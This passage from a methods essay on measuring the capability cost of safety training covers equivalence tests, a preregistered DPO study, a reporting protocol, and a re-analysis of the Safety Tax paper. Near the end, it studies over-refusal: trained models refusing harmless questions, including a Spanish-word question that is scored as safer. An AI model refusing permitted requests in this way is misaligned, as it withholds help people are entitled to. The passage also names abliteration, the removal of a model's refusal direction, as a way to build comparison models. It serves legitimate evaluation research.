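| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 2,000 | 4.0 | 2.8 to 5.2 | Yes | No |

Only the first two would count as "no significant difference", and they justify very different conclusions. The third is a real tax, but too small to matter by the chosen standard. Similar cases appear in *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, where four models did significantly better in one language than in the other, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points and the margin was 10.

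Inconclusive results seem to be common. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals, and about 71 per cent showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. None of 16 published claims that compression had done no meaningful harm included a margin fixed in advance.

### How many questions an equivalence test needs

Suppose the models disagree on 10 per cent of questions. For the 90 per cent interval to extend 1 point either side of the estimate, the number of questions must be

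$$n = \frac{1.645^2 \times 0.10}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}706$$

This isn't enough to show equivalence within 1 point. An interval as wide as the margin fits inside the margin only if the measured tax is exactly zero, which will almost never happen. The interval has to be narrower, so that it still fits when chance moves the estimate away from zero.

For 80 per cent power when the true tax is zero, the test may fail 20 per cent of the time. Half of those failures will be at each edge of the margin, so the formula needs the normal value that chance exceeds 10 per cent of the time, 1.282:

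$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\, d}{m^2} = \frac{8.564 \times 0.10}{0.01^2} \approx 8{,}564$$

Here $m$ is the margin. The table gives rounded results for other cases.

| Disagreement | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,300 | 1,100 | 480 |
| 10% | 8,600 | 2,100 | 950 |
| 20% | 17,100 | 4,300 | 1,900 |

Singh's published tables use 0.842 instead of 1.282, which gives 6,183 questions in the first example. With that many, each edge has a 20 per cent chance of causing a failure, so the power is only 60 per cent. The two-sided test needs nearly 40 per cent more questions than the tables give. However, 6,183 is correct for a one-sided test of whether the loss is smaller than 1 point, with no limit on gains. This non-inferiority test is often all a developer needs. The two-sided test also detects a suspiciously large gain, which may mean that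 something is wrong with the control.

All these numbers hold only if the true tax is zero. If the true tax is 0.5 points, showing that it is under 1 point takes about 24,700 questions, because the true tax is only half as far from the 1-point limit. Clustering multiplies the required number of questions by the design effect.

Disagreement varies between benchmarks, but it doesn't consistently rise or fall with difficulty. In Singh's collection, the median was 14.0 per cent on MMLU, 7.7 per cent on GSM8K and 4.8 per cent on the much harder GPQA. Even at 4.8 per cent, the smallest margin that the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond could support, with one answer per question, is about 4.6 points. Alignment training may change more answers than compression does, so a team should measure disagreement in a pilot before deciding how many questions to use.

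Questions that both models always get right, or always get wrong, provide no evidence of a difference between them. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with some randomness, and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. Leaving those out nearly halved the number of questions needed to test a compressed version and kept 86 per cent of the disagreements. In a tax study, leaving out such questions would work well for a first check. But the missing 14 per cent could include the questions that alignment affects, so the final estimate should use the full test.

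A claim about an alignment method also requires enough training runs. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. With five runs per arm, the 90 per cent interval would extend 1.2 points either side of the estimate even with unlimited questions, which is too wide for a 1-point margin. Reaching 80 per cent power would take about 18 runs per arm, or about six for a 2-point margin. Most teams can therefore show equivalence within 1 point for two particular models but not for an alignment method.

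### Who should set the margin, and on what grounds

The result of an equivalence test can depend on the margin chosen. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language-model designs by how badly they predicted text. Five pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten were at 0.03.

Whoever bears the loss should set the margin. For a commercial model, that is the team responsible for the product or a customer who depends on it. For a legal requirement, it is the regulator. Drug regulators already set such margins. A generic medicine normally passes if the 90 per cent confidence interval for its absorption, relative to the original, lies between 80 and 125 per cent. An alignment method's inventors benefit from a wide margin, so if they must choose it, they should publish it with their reasons before training the final models.

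The best basis for the margin is the smallest loss that would change a decision. If a developer's new version usually improves on the last by 3 points, a 1-point tax cancels a third of that gain, so a 3-point margin would be hard to defend. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used similar reasoning to set a margin of 5 points, because the two groups of models it compared were 30 to 48 points apart and a 5-point difference would hardly affect anyone's choice.

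*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) instead justified a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. This is a weaker justification, because noise limits what a test can detect but doesn't determine how much loss is acceptable. By that reasoning, a noisier test would justify a wider margin. Both papers also report results at other margins, so readers can apply their own standard.

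Even if nobody set a margin in advance, the data can still rule out large losses. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that would contain each 90 per cent interval, and treats that margin as a bound on the effect, not as proof of equivalence. The paper calls the result inconclusive when the bound is too wide to be useful. The same calculation works for any alignment tax published with an interval.

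The paper also warns that small effects can build up when a process is repeated. A developer who accepts a margin of 1 point at each of five training stages could lose almost 5 points in total while passing every test. The margin for each stage should therefore be a share of the total loss the developer will accept.

### Yuan's preregistered study

Yuan's November 2026 study is one of the few alignment-tax experiments built around equivalence tests. Yuan preregistered it, writing down the analysis and the rules for interpreting it before the main training runs. The training data concerned company filings, not safety.

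Yuan used DPO for 180 steps to train a Qwen3.5-4B model that had already been fine-tuned on 862 examples from the same field. Yuan also added a retention term, which was ordinary supervised training on the preferred answers at half weight, to keep the model likely to produce them. Of the 549 training pairs, 378 contrasted a long analytical answer with a shorter one stripped of figures, dates and section references. The other 171 contrasted a correct call to a software tool with a call to the wrong tool.

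The test used eight seeds and three tasks of 160 questions each: extracting three details from a passage, writing a tool call, and choosing one of five labels for a request. The margin was 5 points. To pass, a task needed two 90 per cent intervals inside the margin, one based on variation between seeds and one on variation between questions. At least seven of the eight seeds also had to be within 5 points individually.

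| Task | Before | After | Change | 90% interval, seeds | 90% interval, questions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −2.07 to 0.98 | −1.80 to 0.86 | Equivalent |
| Tool calls | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Equivalence not shown |
| Choosing a label | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | Not equivalent |

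The average change of −11.4 points is not representative of any of the three tasks. A single run would also have been misleading, because the loss on labels ranged from 16.9 to 45.0 points across seeds.

For tool calls, the interval across seeds fits inside the margin, but the eight runs produced 45 new errors on just 17 questions, and five of those questions accounted for 28. The second interval matters because a different set of 160 questions could have given a noticeably different result. Neither interval includes both sources of chance. Adding the two variances gives a rough combined interval of −5.4 to −1.6 for tool calls and −2.4 to 1.3 for extraction, which leaves both verdicts unchanged.

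The strict scorer described earlier falsely lowered extraction accuracy from 0.988 to 0.616. Yuan noticed the problem in a pilot and settled on the more lenient rule before the main runs, so nobody could suspect that the rule was chosen to improve the result. Singh found a similar fault in a standard scorer for GSM8K, which rejected answers with a dollar sign. Changing the rule for finding the answer raised one model's accuracy from 0.232 to 0.566 on the same output.

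On the label task, some of the damage was temporary. Partway through training, the model began to output labels that were in the right style but weren't among the five options, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2".

| Training step | Correct label | Invalid label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| 24–30 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% |
| 84–98 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| 112–138 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
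| 180 | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

Invalid labels became less common after their peak, while wrong choices among the valid labels kept increasing. Even if every invalid label at the end had counted as correct, the model would still have lost about 20 points.

The preregistration has two small weaknesses. Two of the eight seeds repeated the pilot, so Yuan had already seen most of their results, though leaving those seeds out doesn't change any verdict. Also, no independent record confirms the date of the plan.

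The margin is harder to defend. Yuan chose 5 points, or 8 of the 160 questions, as large enough for the study to detect equivalence and small enough to be meaningful, and acknowledges that this was a personal judgement. A 5-point margin is also generous near the top of the scale. Under the curve that Lin and Lin use to relate ability to scores, the loss of ability that lowers a score from 97.5 to 92.5 per cent would lower it by about 20 points on a test where the model started at 50 per cent. The extraction passages also often concerned the same companies and filing sections as the training data, which may have helped the model keep its score.

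The most serious limitation is that the starting checkpoint is the only comparison. The earlier fine-tuning included 130 examples of choosing a label, but the preference data included none. Any further training without such examples might have caused the model to lose the skill. A control trained for 180 steps on the preferred answers alone would show how much of the 30-point loss came from the preference training. The study also has no arm without the retention term, so it can't show whether that term limited the damage or contributed to it.

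The results come from three narrow tasks and one small model, with LoRA applied to 8 of its 32 layers, so they are weak evidence of the size of the tax in a large general assistant. Adding the two missing arms would be cheap, since Yuan ran all the training on Kaggle, which offers free GPU time.

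## A complete protocol and what to report

A team that writes down all its design decisions in one place can more easily notice a gap like the missing control in Yuan's study in time to fix it. The table lists these decisions in order.

| Step | Decision to record | Sign that it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | What the study asks, and the comparison model that follows from it | The conclusion answers a different question |
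| 2. Arms | What each control has in place of the alignment content | A control's safety score moves well away from the starting checkpoint's |
| 3. Matching | The quantity held equal, with each arm's expected total | The totals differ by more than a few per cent |
| 4. Tuning | The range of settings, trials per arm and rule for choosing | The best setting for an arm is at the edge of the range |
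| 5. Checkpoints and seeds | How many of each, and which checkpoint gives the main figure | The tax changes sign between neighbouring checkpoints or between seeds |
| 6. Portfolio | The tests, weights and scoring rules, including the rule for refusals | One arm has many more unreadable or cut-off answers |
| 7. Margin | The largest acceptable loss, who set it and why | The interval would extend past the margin even if the measured tax were zero |
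| 8. Analysis | The formula for the tax, the sources of chance that the interval covers, and any correction for multiple tests | Two people following the plan get different figures from the same data |
| 9. Release | What to publish, where and when | An outsider can't recompute the main figure |

These signs justify investigating a result but not deleting it. For example, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still reports a control that misbehaved far more than the others, and describes it as a possible confound.

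A few of the decisions depend on a pilot. A team needs to know how often the arms disagree before it can choose the number of questions, and it needs to test the starting checkpoint before it can drop tests that are too easy. It should therefore settle the first three steps, run the pilot and the tuning, complete the plan, and only then train the final models with new seeds. The pilot runs don't count towards the estimate.

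### Three versions for different budgets

The costs below are multiples of one alignment run, which means training the aligned model once from its starting checkpoint.

| Version | Final runs | Tuning | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 2 arms × 3 seeds = 6 | 2 arms × 3 learning rates = 6 | 12 |
| Full factorial | 4 arms × 5 seeds × 1.75 = 35 | 4 arms × 4 learning rates × 1.75 = 28 | 63 |
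| One large run, with branches from a late checkpoint | 0.9 + 6 branches × 0.1 = 1.5 | None | 1.5 |
| One large run, with smaller models as controls | 1 + 0.86 | 0.86 | 2.7 |

The minimum version, for a small laboratory, has an aligned arm and a placebo arm, with three seeds and three checkpoints each. Using three seeds instead of the five recommended earlier limits what the team can claim. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the 90 per cent interval extends at least 1.7 points either side of the estimate. The team could detect a tax of 4 points but couldn't show that the tax is below 1 point.

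Testing can take more compute than training. An alignment run on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens, with three passes through the data, takes about 9 million operations per parameter. Generating 1,000-token answers to 10,000 questions takes about 20 million, as much as 2.2 alignment runs. Testing all 18 checkpoints and the starting one would take as much compute as 42 alignment runs. If the team tests the earlier checkpoints on a fixed tenth of the questions, the total falls to about 18 runs.

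The full factorial design combines four arms with three lengths of training. The arms put alignment data, placebo data, extra ordinary data or nothing in the same place in the training mix. Each arm is trained for a quarter, half and all of the normal length, with a complete learning-rate schedule each time, so one set of three runs takes the compute of 1.75 full-length runs. (The arm with nothing added uses slightly less.) This design can show whether the loss from the alignment content grows with longer training. That growth is harder to measure than the tax itself because it is the difference between two taxes, so the part of its standard error that comes from training is about 1.4 times as large.

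A frontier developer may be able to afford only one large run. If it can hold back the alignment data until the last tenth of that run, it can then split the run into six branches from the same checkpoint, three with the alignment data and three without. One of the aligned branches becomes the product. If the alignment data is spread throughout the run, the branches measure only the tax from the last tenth. Multiplying that by ten assumes that every tenth adds the same tax, which is doubtful because some side effects of training appear late.

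The alternative is to train both arms, with three seeds each, at a hundredth, a thirtieth and a tenth of the model's size, using the same data. Suppose the taxes are 2.4, 1.9 and 1.4 points. A straight line fitted to these taxes against the logarithm of model size predicts 0.4 points for the full model. If each small-model tax has a standard error of 0.8 points, the prediction's standard error is about 2.2 times as large, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about −3 to 4, even if the true trend is a straight line. It may not be, since Bai and colleagues found losses in small models and gains in large ones. Branching is better where it is possible, because it tests the model that the developer will release. With either method, researchers should report which part of the result they measured and which they extrapolated.

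### What an outsider needs to recompute the estimate

For every run, the team should publish the configuration files, code version, seed, compute used, and the prompts and chat template from testing. For each dataset, it should report the source, the number of examples and tokens, and who or what wrote the answers. For a placebo dataset, it should also report which neutral example replaces which alignment example.

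The team should publish a file with one row per answer, because readers can't check an interval from average scores alone. Suppose a control scores 70.0 per cent and an aligned model 68.5 per cent on the same 10,000 questions. The share of questions that only one model gets right could be anywhere from 1.5 to 61.5 per cent, so the paired standard error could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.78 points. Each row should give the arm, seed, checkpoint, test, question, group of related questions and verdict, and mark refusals and cut-off answers. Readers can then also apply their own weights or their own rule for refusals.

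The list of runs should include any that crashed or that the team discarded, with the reason for each. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether three reported seeds were the only three or the best of six. *CleanScore* (2026), which proposes a way to audit benchmark scores, is a good example. For one experiment, it lists all sixteen training runs and reports that none failed or was rerun.

The team should also record any changes to the plan. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators who refine a test to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. In a tax study, the team should also record whether it had seen results from the final runs before making each change. If a change affects the main figure, the team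 should also report the figure under the original plan.

All of this should be published with the paper, because promises to share data on request are unreliable. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a reporting checklist for research that uses machine learning, cites a study of 1,792 papers containing such a promise. Researchers who asked for the data got it in only 7 per cent of cases. Even published code often fails to reproduce a paper's results. Two editors of a journal issue spent 13 months trying to reproduce 12 papers and succeeded with seven, so someone outside the project should run the analysis script before publication.

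Alignment research seems to be far from this standard. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), one paper met the criterion for disclosure and none met the criterion for independent verification. The sample is small, so the 95 per cent interval for the share of papers meeting the verification criterion extends to 28 per cent.

### A sample report

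A summary of a minimum study could fit in one paragraph. All the numbers are invented.

> We measured how much capability an 8-billion-parameter model loses when we train it to refuse harmful requests. The comparison model is a placebo fine-tune from the same checkpoint. Its 10,000 harmless examples match our 10,000 refusals in length and format, at 500 tokens on average. Every run made three passes through its data and used 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. We tried three learning rates per arm, then trained each arm with three new seeds. On 10,000 questions that we chose and weighted before the final runs, the aligned model averaged 61.3 per cent and the placebo 62.7, a tax of 1.4 points (90 per cent interval 0.1 to 2.7, covering seeds and questions). The interval extends past our 2-point margin, so we have not shown that the loss is acceptably small. The largest loss was 3.1 points, in reasoning.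 On a safety test that we did not use in training, the aligned model refused 91 per cent of harmful requests and the placebo 58 per cent, a safety gain of 33 points (29 to 37). A third of the way through training, the tax was 0.2 points and the safety gain 24; at two thirds, they were 0.7 and 30. The aligned model refused 6 per cent of harmless requests and the placebo 2 per cent. The starting checkpoint scored 64.0 per cent and refused 60 per cent of harmful requests. We started 13 runs; one crashed and we restarted it. After the pilot, we replaced one coding test that was too easy. We have published the configurations, the data and the verdict on every answer.

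The interval assumes a standard deviation of 0.7 points between runs and a standard error of 0.25 points from the choice of questions. The combined standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.7^2}{3} + 0.25^2} \approx 0.62$$

Multiplying by 2.13, the value for three runs per arm, gives 1.3 points on each side. A before-and-after estimate from the same experiment would have been 2.7 points, almost twice the tax, because the placebo also lost 1.3 points. The earlier checkpoints show that most of the safety gain came in the first third of training. The last third doubled the tax and added only 3 points to the gain, so a shorter run might be better.

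### What existing standards cover

There seems to be no reporting standard specifically for alignment-tax claims. The closest protocol is in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, where Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) measured how safety training affects the helpfulness of answers in different languages. In one experiment, they trained two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 instructions, adding 20,000 English safety examples for one version and 20,000 more ordinary instructions for the other. A judge model then compared their answers to harmless questions that sound sensitive. It preferred the version without safety data 57.9 per cent of the time in English and 41.6 per cent on average in four other languages.

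That comparison is well controlled, but it measures the quality of answers to sensitive questions, not the loss of abilities such as maths. The win rates are also hard to interpret without the share of ties. If no more than 16.8 per cent of the comparisons in the other languages were ties, the judge preferred the safety-trained version at least as often, which would mean no net loss in those languages. A study that uses such comparisons should report wins for both sides.

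*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) applies similar controls to changes in a model's activations. It uses the same chat template for the base and aligned models, then subtracts the average change on harmless prompts from the change on safety-related ones. This separates the effect of alignment from that of formatting, but it doesn't measure capability.

More general standards cover how to test a model. NIST published the first draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results, and was open for public comment until 31 March. The International Network's July guide builds on that draft and still links to it, so NIST had probably not finalised AI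 800-2 by then. The guide recommends the same scoring rules for every model but allows different prompts when the aim is to get each model's best performance. It excludes refusal testing and the interpretation of results, so a tax study needs other guidance for measuring its safety gain and deciding what caused a loss.

AI 800-3 is a finished report, which NIST released on 19 February. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend stating the assumptions behind an estimate and demonstrate generalized linear mixed models on results from 22 language models. These estimate the models' abilities and the questions' difficulty together. They can give narrower intervals than simple averages, but they depend on more assumptions. The report compares finished models, so a tax study would have to add a term for the training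 run:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu - \tau A + u_{\text{run}} + v_{\text{question}} + w_{\text{question}}A$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, $\mu$ sets the control's overall level, and $A$ is 1 for the aligned arm and 0 for the control. The terms $u$ and $v$ allow for differences between runs and between questions, and $w$ allows alignment to affect some questions more than others. The tax is $\tau$, and its interval accounts for variation across both seeds and questions, whereas Yuan had to calculate two separate intervals. Because $\tau$ is on a logarithmic scale, the loss in points depends on the control's accuracy. If $\tau$ is 0.1 and the control has a 70 per cent chance of answering a typical question correctly, alignment lowers that chance by 2.1 points, but it lowers a 95 per cent chance by only 0.5. The report should therefore convert the tax back into points.

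The most detailed guide for the write-up is the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Several apply directly to a tax study: the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and whether the developer registered in advance what would count against its conclusion. Outsiders can apply the criteria to published reports, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) does for three from spring 2025. However, the standard does not cover the quality of the experiment itself, and its "baseline" is human performance, not a control model.

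In *REFORMS* (*Science Advances*, 2024), Kapoor and colleagues come closer to asking for a control. Their 32-item checklist includes details of tuning, a script that reproduces the results, and a justification that comparisons use appropriate baselines. It is meant for research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, and it excludes work whose main aim is to improve machine-learning methods. It therefore covers a study of what alignment does to capability, but probably not a paper proposing a new alignment method, although such papers often report a tax.

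These standards would improve testing and reporting in almost any tax study. The researcher still has to decide which control to train, how to match its compute, and how to weigh a loss of capability against a gain in safety.

### Reporting safety and capability together

In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety. They conclude that researchers should measure safety, usefulness and fit with people's preferences together instead of assuming that safety always makes a model less useful. For defences against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), they recommend a single table showing harmful answers, performance on harmless tasks, false refusals and added compute, along with the number of attempts the attacker had.

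The measured safety gain depends heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose an attack succeeds 5 per cent of the time against the placebo and 1 per cent against the aligned model, and each attempt is independent. The gain is 4 points for one attempt and 36 points for 100, but almost zero for 1,000, because the attack then nearly always succeeds against both. A tax study should fix the number of attempts in advance, just as it fixes the benchmark weights. Many developers don't publish the figures needed for this comparison. Ulurmak and Kurban found that success rates for 100 attempts had been reported for only two of the ten models they examined.

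The safety test also needs a different judge from the one used in training. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that when two measures share a judge, both can make the same errors and hide a real difference.

### Objections

Cost is the most common objection, but an estimate relative to a given starting checkpoint only requires repeating the training after it. Yoon and colleagues use the phrase "prohibitively expensive" for training models from scratch with and without safety alignment. For Olmo 3, the 32-billion-parameter model described earlier, repeating all of post-training once would have added about nine days to the 56 that base training and post-training took together. A single extra run would provide the missing control, though it wouldn't show how much results vary. For a small fine-tune, the whole minimum version is cheap. A team that can't afford any control can still publish a before-and-after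 figure, provided it doesn't attribute the loss to alignment.

Developers may also object that the protocol would reveal trade secrets or dangerous material. They can publish the verdict on each answer without disclosing the training data, and report compute as a ratio between arms instead of a total. If details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers share them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include its statement in the report. The same arrangement could protect trade secrets, although readers would have to trust the body that checked the details.

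If a model's weights are public, outsiders can make an approximate comparison model by removing the internal direction most responsible for refusals, a technique known as abliteration. It requires no training data. Yoon and colleagues used abliteration for their main results and compared it with their two trained versions. The alignment tax was highest in English with both methods, but the results for Chinese differed. The abliterated model's win rate was 1.8 points lower in Chinese than in English, while the win rate of the version trained without safety training was 16.4 points lower. The methods used models of different sizes with different safety training, so the gap doesn't show which is more accurate. An abliterated model is useful for a rough check, but it can't replace a control because it has still been through safety training and may retain some of its other effects.

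Preregistration need not slow down fast-moving work, because the plan covers only the final estimate that a developer publishes or uses for an important decision. A developer that compares a dozen recipes a week has no reason to preregister each comparison. The nine entries in the protocol table fit on a page, and posting that page to a public registry takes minutes and gives it an independent date. If the plan turns out to be wrong, for example because a scoring program is faulty, the team can correct it and report both results. Preregistration also lets readers see which predictions failed. In Yuan's paper, for example, a preregistered prediction about the preference data proved false.

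### A checklist for tax claims

Nine requirements summarize the protocol and can be used to judge any published claim, though they aren't equally important. Without a suitable control, readers can't attribute a loss to alignment, however precise the figures are. A study that lacks only extra seeds may still measure the right thing, but imprecisely.

1. Stated comparison: the claim names the model with which the aligned model is compared.
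2. Matched compute: the control used the same training compute, or the report gives the difference and explains it.
3. Control without alignment content: at least one arm had the same kind of training with the alignment data or reward left out or replaced.
4. Several checkpoints: the report gives results for at least three points in training in each arm.
5. Several seeds: each arm has at least three training runs, and the estimate averages over them.
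6. Portfolio fixed in advance: the team chose the tests, weights and scoring rules before it saw the final results.
7. Intervals: the tax has an uncertainty interval that covers both questions and training runs.
8. Safety gain reported: the report gives the improvement in safety over the same comparison model, on a test that the team didn't use for training.
9. Materials released: outsiders can recompute the estimate from published configurations, data descriptions and item-level results, and can see discarded runs and changes to the plan.

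## A claim examined: does safety training make reasoning models worse?

A much-cited claim about the alignment tax comes from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which reported that safety training made reasoning models much safer but much worse at maths and science, and that the trade-off seemed unavoidable. The paper calculated the tax by subtracting the models' scores after safety training from their scores before it. Other teams have since repeated the training with different methods and data, which makes it possible to work out how much of the claim holds.

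### What the experiment found

Huang and colleagues started from s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason through supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned all its weights for five epochs on 1,000 safety examples from either DirectRefusal or SafeChain. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every harmful request is followed by the same reasoning, "I should not answer this question!", and then a refusal. In SafeChain, an earlier dataset from another team, each answer follows several paragraphs of reasoning about the request.

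They tested each model on AIME 2024, GPQA and the MATH500 maths problems. To measure safety, they gave it 1,000 harmful requests from the BeaverTails collection and counted the answers that a moderation model judged harmful.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct (before reasoning training) | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
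| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model 8 points worse on average than the one without reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the average by 7 points.

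### How much could be chance

The paper gives no intervals, but they are easy to estimate from the scores, which fit the usual 30, 198 and 500 questions. Without the individual answers, the two scores have to be treated as if they came from separate sets of questions. For GPQA after SafeChain training, the 95 per cent interval extends

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5859 \times 0.4141 + 0.5152 \times 0.4848}{198}} \approx 0.098$$

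or 9.8 points, on either side of the measured drop. The same calculation for each test gives these drops in points:

| Test | After SafeChain | After DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 ± 24.0 | 26.7 ± 21.3 |
| GPQA | 7.1 ± 9.8 | 23.2 ± 9.6 |
| MATH500 | 4.2 ± 3.8 | 42.8 ± 5.0 |

The intervals for the DirectRefusal drops exclude zero on all three tests. Only one SafeChain interval does, and that drop would not be significant after Holm's correction for three tests. The average SafeChain drop is 7.1 ± 8.7 points, and the interval is wide mainly because 30 AIME questions get a third of the weight. If every question counts equally, the number of correct answers falls from 586 to 548 out of 728, a drop of 5.2 ± 3.9 points. SafeChain training probably did some harm, but the strength of the evidence depends on how one combines the tests.

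The SafeChain model answered 14 fewer GPQA questions correctly. With paired data, the interval for that drop would exclude zero if the two models' results differed on less than about 26 per cent of the questions. Pairing can't help much on AIME, because the net loss is only three questions. Even if the model had lost those three and gained none, an exact test would give p = 0.25.

These intervals also leave out differences between training runs, which may be large. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal again, with the same learning rate and number of epochs. (Tiansheng Huang is an author of both papers.) The GPQA score was again about 35, but the MATH500 score was 74.4 instead of 48.8. That gap is too large to come from the choice of questions, so it must come from the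 training run or from differences in testing, such as the 5,000-token limit that Xie and colleagues set on reasoning and answer together. They found a drop of 18 points on MATH500, still large but less than half the original figure.

### What the comparison leaves out

Chance doesn't explain the DirectRefusal result, but the experiment had no placebo arm, so it can't separate the effect of the refusals from the effect of the one-sentence reasoning.

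The training settings could also be responsible. Huang and colleagues report only one learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵. The smaller models of Lin, Wang and colleagues lost about 31 points of general capability at a tenth of that rate. The two studies used different models and data, but without results at a second learning rate, nobody can tell how much of the loss Huang and colleagues found was avoidable.

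Training on SafeChain also used more compute than training on DirectRefusal, taking 0.245 hours rather than 0.167. This is a flaw in the design, but it can't explain why DirectRefusal did more damage, since training on it was shorter. The difference in damage more likely comes from the examples in the two datasets.

The results for a second model, LIMO-32B, raise another problem. SafeChain cut its GPQA score from 49.49 to 41.41, while harmful answers went from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. Taken at face value, the model got worse at GPQA without becoming safer, so the loss can't be a trade-off for safety. Both changes are within the range of chance (8.1 ± 9.8 points for GPQA and 1.0 ± 4.0 for harmful answers). For a third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, SafeChain reduced harmful answers by 8.6 points and GPQA by only 1.0.

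The safety scores may make DirectRefusal look more effective than it is, because its requests come from the same BeaverTails collection as the test. Some of the requests are also not very harmful. A language learner might reasonably ask one of the paper's examples, "what is the f word in spanish?", but a model that refuses to answer it is scored as safer.

The paper doesn't report how often the trained models refused the maths and science questions. Xie and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 refused none of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in the XSTest benchmark before training on DirectRefusal. After training, it refused about half of them. If the 32-billion-parameter model sometimes refused maths problems too, part of the drop in its scores came from false refusals rather than lost ability.

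### The same refusals with LoRA

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the DirectRefusal data and changed the training method. They fine-tuned three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, either updating all the weights for five epochs or using LoRA for ten. They tested a checkpoint from every epoch on AIME, GPQA and two sets of programming tasks, sampling eight answers per question.

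Full fine-tuning again made the models safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe while keeping their reasoning close to the original level. Some scores still dropped slightly, for example the 14-billion-parameter model's in programming and the 8-billion-parameter model's on AIME, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved. The results appear only in plots without uncertainty intervals, so they can't rule out a tax of a few points. They do show that most of the large loss came from the training method, because training on the same refusals with LoRA did far less damage.

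The explanation that Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer concerns rank, the number of independent directions in which training can change a weight matrix. Full fine-tuning changed most layers in dozens of directions, whereas LoRA worked well with a rank of 1. In a simplified linear model, they prove that once the rank $r$ is high enough to learn the safety task, the damage to the old ability is at most roughly proportional to

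$$\frac{r - r_{\text{safety}}}{d_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{safety}}$ is the rank the safety task needs, and $d_{\text{old}}$ measures how many directions the old ability is spread across. A complex ability such as reasoning should therefore tolerate LoRA better than a simple one. As the theory predicts, LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off when used to train a small chat model without special reasoning ability.

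The learning rate may be a simpler explanation. Both methods used 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is modest for LoRA but high for full fine-tuning. A lower rate might have preserved the fully fine-tuned models' reasoning just as well, so the experiment doesn't show that LoRA is necessary.

It also gives more evidence that refusals affect capability scores. The standard programming test starts each answer for the model with a line introducing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that line because it pushes fully fine-tuned models to write code when they would otherwise often refuse. They suspect the line also explains the surprisingly high programming scores that the SafeChain team reported for safety-trained models.

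A low tax with LoRA can also mean that the model learned little. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on DirectRefusal, applying LoRA only to some of the attention weights. On average across the nine models, the reasoning score fell by just 1.3 points, but harmful answers on HarmBench fell only from 49 to 37 per cent, and refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose by 42 points. The loss that users notice had largely shifted from wrong answers to false refusals, which a reasoning benchmark does not measure.

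### When "no loss" is only a label

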